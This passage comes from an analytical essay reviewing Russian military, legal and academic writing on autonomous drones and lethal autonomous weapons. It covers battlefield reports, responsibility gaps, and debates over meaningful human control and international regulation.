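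Burenok worked from open sources, many of them Russian news and military websites. His test-range figures for Russian air defence also come from a news site. According to them, the radar of the Tor missile system detects small drones at only 3 to 4 kilometres, and the Pantsir-S1 detects them at 3 to 5 kilometres. That is about the minimum range of the Pantsir's missiles, so by the time the crew sees a drone, it is almost too close to shoot at. He wants air defence and jamming combined into single systems, as well as new technical means of countering drones.

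His main recommendation on autonomy is to automate the chain from finding a target to destroying it. When one unit spots a target, every unit should learn of it, and the network should then choose a weapon, strike, check the result and report it. He writes that people should be excluded from this chain as far as possible because they slow the assignment of targets so much that a mobile enemy gets away.

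Burenok's evidence supports giving Russian commanders better software, but it does not show that an army gains by removing the commander. He lists the software that Ukraine uses, including the American company Palantir's data analysis and the Ukrainian systems Delta and Kropyva. By his own description, Palantir's software recommends how to strike targets, and Delta helps people decide faster. The Ukrainian army, his example, has kept its commanders. The Institute for the Study of War supports Burenok on the narrower point about software, since it also found Russia trying to catch up with Ukraine's shared battlefield picture.

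Burenok also writes that the sky over the front is so full of drones, aircraft, missiles and even birds that radar crews cannot tell whose drone is whose. Fitting drones with the identification equipment that crewed aircraft carry would be technically easy, but the equipment is highly secret and the enemy would certainly capture some of it. Burenok concludes that losing a drone to friendly fire may do less harm than losing the secret. He wants new methods of identification, including for ground targets, down to the individual soldier. Until these exist, the chain without people that he recommends would sometimes fire on its own side. He does not discuss how the two proposals fit together.

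In Burenok (2025), in *New Technologies in a Special Military Operation*, the subject is entirely what the enemy has. The article rests mostly on Russian news sites, and he marks several of their claims as alleged. He covers these systems:

- "Sky Fortress", a Ukrainian network of 10,000 acoustic sensors that tracks incoming drones and reportedly helped to stop 80 out of 84 in one attack
- V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that can work without satellite navigation or a radio link, and that found a Russian Buk air defence system in August 2024 and called in rocket fire on it
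- Bolt-M, an American attack quadcopter whose operator draws a box on a map display, enters the task and launches
- Dovbush, a Ukrainian drone that carries six small attack drones under its wing and relays their radio signals
- Tytan, a German interceptor that an operator still steers, though its maker is working on autonomous guidance

Burenok worries most about these systems being combined. A V-BAT could find targets and pass them to a group of waiting Bolt-Ms, which would amount to an "aerial minefield", and a Dovbush could carry the Bolt-Ms further. Sky Fortress could direct autonomous interceptors in the same way. He admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it may not be far off, because Ukrainian firms have collected two million hours of drone video for training AI. He does not say how Russia should respond.

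Some of this is weakly sourced. He says Bolt appeared on the battlefield in 2024, but his footnote leads to a Lenta.ru item about the drone's presentation in the United States. The forecast held up fairly well, though. In May 2025, a few months after the article, a Ukrainian company and then the Ukrainian government announced "mother drones" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War, which reports the announcements, could not tell how well these drones worked.

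### A cheaper aircraft for the deep targets

Dolzhenkov, Chunikhin and two colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Technologies and Evolving Approaches*, list Burenok's 2024 article as their first reference but are less impressed by small drones. They accept that mass use of cheap drones near the front has worked, but argue that in a large war most of the important targets, such as command posts and concentrations of troops, would lie 100 to 500 kilometres behind the line. Small drones cannot reach them, and air defences now keep crewed aircraft away.

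They want a fast drone that flies from an airfield, costs about 30 per cent as much as a crewed strike aircraft, and works in groups. One aircraft would scout, another would jam, and others would strike or act as decoys. Some would be lost on each mission, so none should cost too much or need to last more than 100 to 300 flying hours. They estimate that performing the whole range of tasks this way would cost 1.5 to 2 times less than using cruise missiles and other alternatives.

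Dolzhenkov and colleagues take as their model the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims at drones costing up to 30 million dollars each that fly alongside crewed aircraft or alone. They reconstruct the programme from American budget documents, think-tank analysis and the trade press. They name several foreign prototypes but no Russian ones. Parts of the article were out of date by the time it appeared, since it describes first flights in February and August 2024 as happening "this year".

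Their most original proposal is to develop the autonomy software for such a drone separately from the airframe and keep retraining it on new data throughout the aircraft's life, as a routine part of maintenance. Airframes now improve slowly and AI improves fast, so a ministry that orders both together gets an aircraft with ten-year-old software. The plan would need a national system for collecting and storing military data, and they ask the government to adopt a draft AI programme for weapons as soon as possible.

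Russian experience suggests that industry is a bigger obstacle than the idea itself. CSIS traces the case of Kronshtadt, a private company that in 2021 presented Grom, a combat drone meant to command up to ten smaller drones. Three years later the company could show only a revised airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt and a state aviation institute did develop Mushtra-E, a system that retrains a drone's neural networks on the user's own images. This is close to what Dolzhenkov and colleagues ask for, though they do not mention it. CSIS concludes that cheap drones with one or two simple AI functions have served Russia better than ambitious designs. This is convincing for targets near the front, but a cheap drone such as the Molniya-2 flies about 80 kilometres, so the conclusion does not address Dolzhenkov and colleagues' point about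 targets at 300 kilometres.

### Russian drones in use, 2025 and 2026

The autonomous drone groups that Burenok feared Ukraine would use soon appeared on the Russian side. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still assessed that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Machine vision could track a moving target but could not tell targets apart without human help. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years called it "raw" and said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

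The same analysis describes an exception, a new type of drone that found, classified and chose its own targets and did not need an operator to approve the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six whose members could recognise one another by their coloured wings.

CSIS calls what is evidently the same drone the V2U and judges it likely to be fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists took apart several recovered drones. Those recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, while those from October and November had no communication equipment, only a camera, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks.

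Without a modem, nobody could steer the drone or call it back, but it might still have been flying to fixed coordinates, as a missile can, rather than choosing its own target. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the software, and accounts of the software differ. CSIS writes that the V2U relies on contrast, shape and motion and does not classify what it sees. But it also identifies the onboard network as YOLOv5, which engineers normally train to sort objects into classes, so the Institute for the Study of War's account seems more likely.

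In the most alarming incident in the CSIS study, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved, which makes the incident weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks.

Claims about the Lancet need similar caution. One operator said that an AI feature he called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancet strikes on fast-moving targets told CSIS that the flight paths looked more like human steering. The Molniya matters more in terms of scale. Every mass-produced version has basic machine vision, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

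By the summer of 2026 the Molniya itself had apparently moved from one column of the table to the other. On 6 July about six Molniyas struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that reported the Ukrainian findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they sent no radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The computer from this strike was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of target it was trained to attack.

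All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The evidence that Russia is flying such drones is therefore better than the evidence about this strike. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a person in the loop. There may have been earlier ones, because CSIS had already linked civilian casualties to the V2U.

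Who chose the target is also less clear than it appears from the headlines. Investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks an object there, such as a propane tank. If the target is the station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit, but if the target is the tank, the software selected it. The second reading fits the Red Cross definition better, since the operator did not know exactly what the drone would strike, but a government that wanted to deny using LAWS could defend the first.

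According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from attacks by these systems had been reported by late August.

### How far the military authors discuss law

Neither Burenok nor Dolzhenkov's group discusses the law of war. Burenok recommends taking people out of the strike chain without asking whether a commander could still judge harm to civilians. Dolzhenkov and colleagues include users' trust in autonomous systems, but not legality, among the questions they leave for later. This is not very surprising for engineers writing in an armaments journal. Sergeantov and his co-authors do mention rules, but only to predict that the main rule of future conflicts will be that there are no rules and "nothing is forbidden".

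The exception is Colonel of Justice E.A. Glukhov, a military lawyer whose August 2022 article is the third in the CNA collection. He draws on Russian legislation, official strategies and press reports on foreign weapons. The Russian machines he names, the Uran-9 and Nerekhta ground robots, had operators 1.5 kilometres away. He takes his distinction between automation and AI from Burenok.

Glukhov contradicts the diplomats on two points. He writes that autonomous weapons can already search for a person, decide and kill without an operator, and he cites Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 as a recorded case. He also writes that Russia has almost no law on military AI, and complains that no international treaties cover the use of new military technologies. He notes that neither international nor Russian law requires a person to take part when a robot kills.

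He concludes from this that without rules on how to use such a machine, nobody can be punished for misusing it, because the Russian constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence when it was committed. He overstates the gap in the law, since existing law already covers deliberate attacks on civilians. His argument is much stronger for harm that nobody intended. Human Rights Watch raised the same problem, and Glukhov adds that software that learns may change until neither its developer nor its operator can be held responsible for what it does.

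Glukhov asks the state to specify which decisions must stay with people, which weapons must never have AI, and when a machine may fire without approval, such as at a missile approaching a command post. The machine should also stop attacking when someone raises a white flag. He says operators need the right to reject the computer's advice without being punished, or they will press whatever button it recommends, like "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He does not oppose military AI, and concludes that the state that wins the race to create it will gain a critical military advantage, provided that it stays within the law.

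## Scholars who ask for firmer human control

Glukhov was a serving officer when he asked the state to reserve some decisions for people. Several civilian academics, most of them at state universities, have since made related demands. Alexander Evseev, who teaches international law at the Russian State University of Justice in Moscow, has worked out the legal side in the most detail. In *"Beautiful Future"? Artificial Intelligence and International Crimes* (2025), published in the HSE University Journal of International Law, he asks whom a court could convict when an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed, and argues that quite often there is nobody.

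### Four degrees of autonomy

Evseev takes from the military literature a scale with four steps:

1. The software suggests several targets and the operator chooses.
2. The software chooses a target and the operator must confirm it.
3. The software chooses a target and the operator may cancel the attack.
4. The software chooses a target and strikes without asking anyone.

He writes that only the fourth step is strictly a LAWS, though some authors also count drones with a human operator, such as the American Reaper.

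The scale records what an operator is allowed to do, which can differ greatly from what the operator has time to do. The Israeli army, for example, used software called Lavender to draw up lists of suspected militants in Gaza. According to PIR Center's *Hacking the Future*, a yearbook chapter on AI and new military technologies, Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 for their likely links to militants and at its peak marked up to 37,000 people as potential targets. It says that with Lavender and a companion system, Gospel, officers could decide on an attack within 20 seconds, and up to 80 per cent of targets were approved without a detailed human check. A person still approved the strikes, so Lavender belongs near the second step of the scale, but 20 seconds is hardly enough to examine the evidence against anyone. These figures should be treated with some caution because PIR Center's footnotes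 on Lavender cite an Indian broadcaster and a website called Prepare for Change instead of the original investigation.

### Whom a court could convict

Criminal law generally punishes people for harm they intended, or at least knew would follow. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search a district for military trucks and it destroys an ambulance. The commander did not choose the ambulance and may have had no reason to expect the mistake, and the programmer never heard of the mission. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, and Evseev calls it a "lacuna of impunity". Human Rights Watch had raised the problem years earlier. Evseev adds a search through existing criminal law for a rule that would close the gap.

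He begins with the doctrine that a person who commits a crime through somebody else is guilty of it. German lawyers call this the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", and English-speaking lawyers call it perpetration by another. Applied to LAWS, it would make the manufacturer answer for defects that led to grave violations, and the operator for misuse on the battlefield. But several companies in different countries usually write the software, and international criminal law has not held organisations guilty since Nuremberg. The doctrine also requires the somebody else to be a person, so a court that applied it to LAWS would be treating the weapon as one.

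A second doctrine, on natural and probable consequences, does not require intent, but the accused must have foreseen the crime as a likely result. Under a similar rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor would have to prove that the maker or operator knew of the weapon's flaws, believed that harm was bound to follow and went ahead anyway. Evseev thinks such cases are extremely rare.

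That leaves commanders, who under Article 28 of the Statute are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they should have known of them and failed to act. The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, whom Evseev follows closely here, objects that machines are not "forces". He would add a clause making commanders liable if they could foresee that an autonomous weapon was about to do serious harm to protected people or objects. Evseev doubts that a commander with no technical education can foresee what the developers cannot. Both would therefore limit liability to cases where the commander had seen a specific warning, for example when a weapon had strayed off course in tests and the commander used it in combat anyway.

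Evseev includes politicians in his opening list of candidates but never makes a case against them, even though he reports that President Obama personally approved American drone strikes on suspected terrorists.

This is a problem for the Foreign Ministry's principle that the official who orders a weapon's use is responsible for it. But the gap in responsibility is narrower than it first looks. Ordinary weapons also malfunction and kill the wrong people, and criminal law does not try to punish every accident. A state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty, a possibility that Evseev hardly considers. The new problem with autonomous weapons seems to be that they may kill the wrong people even when nothing has broken and nobody has disobeyed an order.

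### Why the machine cannot be the defendant

One way to close the gap would be to make the weapon itself a legal person. Evseev does not find this absurd. In 2017 a European Parliament committee suggested such a status for the most advanced robots, and the law already recognises some unusual legal persons. New Zealand has given legal standing to rivers, and in 1925 the Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from British India, accepted that a Hindu idol could be a party to a case, represented by a person.

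Evseev still rejects electronic personhood, mostly with arguments from Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court. A machine has no attitude towards what it has done, so it cannot be guilty in the sense criminal law requires. It owns nothing with which to compensate victims, and imprisoning it would be pointless. The comparison with companies, which many countries prosecute, does not help much either. Weigend argues that courts punish a company for failing to train its staff or for tolerating disorder, whereas a weapon's error is more likely to be a technical fault. Evseev concludes that electronic personhood is premature and expects the question to return as the systems improve.

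M.V. Shudrik, a doctoral student at St Petersburg State University, reaches the same conclusion more quickly. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Contemporary Military Conflicts* (2025), he warns against a legal loophole that would move responsibility from operators to programs, and he thinks operators bear at least moral responsibility in any case. PIR Center is less consistent. It blames the people who set Lavender's parameters for any violations, but later says that how responsibility is divided between developer, operator and "the AI itself" needs more study.

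### The dignity argument

Many opponents of LAWS argue that being killed on a machine's decision degrades people, however accurate the machine is. Evseev explains the argument through a German case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany allowed its air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2006, partly because it would turn the passengers into objects, killed to save people on the ground. Opponents of LAWS argue similarly that a human attacker can think about the situation and take moral responsibility for the choice, and that if nobody does so, nobody has recognised the victim as a human being.

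Evseev believes other considerations partly remove this objection. He writes that emotion is more of a weakness than a strength in moral decisions, and that operators get tired and misread information. He also argues that machines will keep improving while people stay as they are, an argument also made by supporters of self-driving cars.

It is a weak reply to the German judgment, in which the court ruled out shooting down the airliner even though doing so might well have saved more lives than it would have taken. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, treats dignity as a matter of human rights law, separate from whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. Better sensors help with telling them apart, but they don't address the objection to a machine deciding at all.

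A few pages later, Evseev gives a good reason to want human judgement after all. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and reported it as such. (Evseev connects the incident with the NATO exercise Able Archer, which took place some weeks later.) Evseev also writes that a machine will never refuse a criminal order, as a person can. Petrov's example is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Ministry's view that an operator's moral attitudes are a human weakness, and with Evseev's own rebuttal. Human judgement may be a liability in reading a blurred image but a safeguard in deciding whether to fire at all. Any rule on human control would have to separate these two tasks, which Evseev does not do.

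He acknowledges more frankly that replacing infantry with machines would save many lives, but mostly those of one's "own" soldiers, and that it would not yet prevent civilian deaths on the other side.

### What control would have to include

Evseev concludes that people must keep "meaningful human control" over LAWS. He quotes a Russian delegate who objected in November 2022 that the concept had nothing to do with law and would only politicise the discussion. Evseev replies that some form of it will establish itself anyway, because criminal law needs it. If a person controls the weapon, a court can try that person. He fears that without such control, commanders will say "it wasn't us, it was the machine!"

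This argument makes control a condition for applying the law that Russia says is sufficient. It is cleverer than an appeal to ethics because the ministry already accepts that a human must be responsible. But Evseev asks only for "a certain degree" of control and never says how much. A commander who sets the area and duration of an attack has some control but may still be unable to foresee which vehicle the weapon will hit, in which case the responsibility gap remains.

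A. A. Kovalev, of the presidential academy that trains Russian civil servants, comes closer to a usable standard. In *Implementation of Autonomous Digital Platforms in the Military Sphere* (2025), he writes that the human role must not be nominal and that an operator should be able to monitor the system, interpret its decisions and correct them. He doubts operators can do this now. With the Israeli Harop or the Chinese Wing Loong II, he says, the operator may only set the initial parameters, after which the interface and technical delays limit any intervention. Operators also often cannot reconstruct how the software reached its answer.

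Kovalev's three abilities would make a strict legal test, although he writes about management and institutions and does not offer them as one. The Molniya drone described earlier would fail the test for the last few hundred metres of an attack once jamming had cut the link, even though a person had picked the target. The requirement to interpret decisions would also directly contradict Moscow's rejection of "explainability". Kovalev is not entirely consistent, because he also says that the operator keeps the key powers to stop or correct an operation even in the most advanced systems.

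Ekaterina Gnatik, a philosopher at RUDN University in Moscow, explains why the answers of AI systems are hard to interpret. Her *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published in the RUDN Journal of Philosophy, contrasts older programs, which reasoned from rules their makers had written, with neural networks, which find patterns in large amounts of data. A neural network may predict very accurately even though no one, including its creators, can say why it gave a particular answer. On a battlefield, operators also have less time to think, so they must act quickly on advice they cannot check. She regards the removal of people from decisions as the main threat in the militarization of AI.

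Gnatik describes no combat case, so her article explains the mechanism better than it shows how often it causes harm. Ten of her 22 references are to the Defence Ministry's journal *Voennaya Mysl*. From it she takes Burenok's definition of military AI as software that decides under great uncertainty and can rewrite itself, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion from what he later recommended. Some military writers evidently worry about losing control too. She quotes three contributors to the journal, Protasov, Shirmanov and Radomanov, who warned in 2023 that small software errors could add up to a failure of deterrence, especially once attackers and defenders both relied on AI and their systems began to react to each other.

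PIR Center wants to "rethink" meaningful human control. It calls the principle fundamental, but it also expects the human role to keep shrinking and asks for flexible rules to match. The rethink might mean stronger safeguards or a lower standard, and the chapter gives no definition that would show which.

### Whether new rules are needed

None of these authors expects to stop the technology. Evseev writes that science develops by its own logic, and that the task is to prevent its harmful effects without trying to slow it down. Shudrik calls further development inevitable, although he thinks AI has so far mostly supplemented existing weapons and has not produced a new kind of war. The defenders of the official position would agree with both of them.

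They differ more over what should follow. Evseev writes that Russia, as a sovereign state, may take any position on LAWS and choose any forum for discussing limits, but it must not encourage impunity by blocking every attempt to bring the development of these weapons under international control. This is remarkably direct criticism of policy for a Russian legal journal in wartime, though he does not call for a treaty. Until states agree, he would rely on the Martens Clause. The only new legal text he discusses in any detail is Weigend's addition to the Rome Statute, and Russia is not a party to that treaty.

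PIR Center makes the boldest institutional proposal. It suggests that international bodies audit military AI for compliance with IHL, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. It also envisions conventions whose technical annexes update automatically as the technology changes. Kozyulin, who sits on its board, considers verification impossible, and the comparison with nuclear inspection does little to answer him. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but an army can load different software the day after they leave. An audit might still show outsiders whether a weapon had passed serious tests, which a secret Article 36 review does not.

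The same chapter repeats the official view that existing law is enough for LAWS, and does not comment on the mismatch. It also reports that after pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, killing 12 people and injuring about 3,000 by PIR Center's figures, Russia asked for binding agreements to prevent similar attacks. Russia has also proposed a binding convention on information security, while Western states prefer voluntary norms. Moscow therefore has no general objection to binding rules for new military technology. It must have a more specific reason for opposing a treaty on LAWS, and its own interest in the weapons is an obvious candidate.

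Shudrik asks for clear zones of responsibility, international cooperation and stricter checks on the parameters built into algorithms, but does not say whether these measures need a treaty. He thinks the law is falling well behind the technology. Gnatik ends by calling for new global approaches to security but proposes nothing more specific.

Pavel Sharikov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Europe, does not clearly belong in this group. His *International Regulations of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), in IMEMO's journal, surveys American policy, then the European Union and NATO, then the GGE. He worries most that LAWS are expendable, fairly cheap to replace and need no extra soldiers, which could give one side a strategic advantage and upset the military balance. That concern is more about stability than human control. In his abstract, he mentions the main possible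 directions for regulation but endorses none. He also wrongly describes the 2023 First Committee resolution there as one "banning LAWS", although it banned nothing.

### Whose weapons appear in the examples

Almost all the harm described in this literature is done by countries other than Russia. Evseev's examples are American drone strikes, Israel's Lavender and a series of German court cases. PIR Center's are Lavender, Gospel, the pager attacks and an American intelligence programme called COMPASS. The weapons Kovalev discusses are Israeli, Chinese and South Korean. Evseev names the United States and Israel as leaders in LAWS and adds that "perhaps" one should mention China and Russia.

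Hardly any of these cases involves a weapon at the fourth step of Evseev's scale. One of his main examples is a German-ordered air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, which killed 91 civilians by his count. A German colonel had checked with an informant at least seven times that no civilians were nearby. People made every decision, and the human control that Evseev wants to preserve did not prevent the deaths. He also cites a 2019 judgment on American drone strikes in Yemen, and says it held Germany jointly responsible. The court had only told the German government to check whether the strikes were lawful, and a higher court overturned that ruling the following year. The cases are poor evidence that autonomy makes war more dangerous for civilians, but they do not weaken his argument about criminal responsibility, which depends on how the law works.

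These scholars mostly mention Russia's own war in passing. Evseev describes swarms of drones that regroup without an operator to overwhelm air defences. He writes that such drones may drop their load on civilian sites and that this has happened "more than once" in the present Russian-Ukrainian confrontation, but he does not say which side's drones they were or what they hit. Shudrik discusses Russian military AI, but his account of its use in Ukraine comes from an article by the American analyst Samuel Bendett for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

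Russian law gives authors a reason to be careful. Since March 2022, the Code of Administrative Offences has punished publicly "discrediting" the armed forces with a fine, and a repeat offence within a year is a crime. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code, added the same month, punishes spreading "knowingly false" information about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin under that article to eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. An academic who documented a Russian drone strike on civilians would be taking a similar risk.

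These laws may have shaped the choice of examples, but none of the authors says so, and there are other explanations. Courts, journalists and former operators have documented American strikes for two decades, while information about Russian weapons is secret. Most of the detailed evidence on Russian drones that choose their own targets also appeared after Evseev's article. The laws have not prevented all criticism, since Evseev told his government in print to stop blocking international oversight. But neither he nor the others have tested their arguments on a named Russian weapon that harmed civilians.
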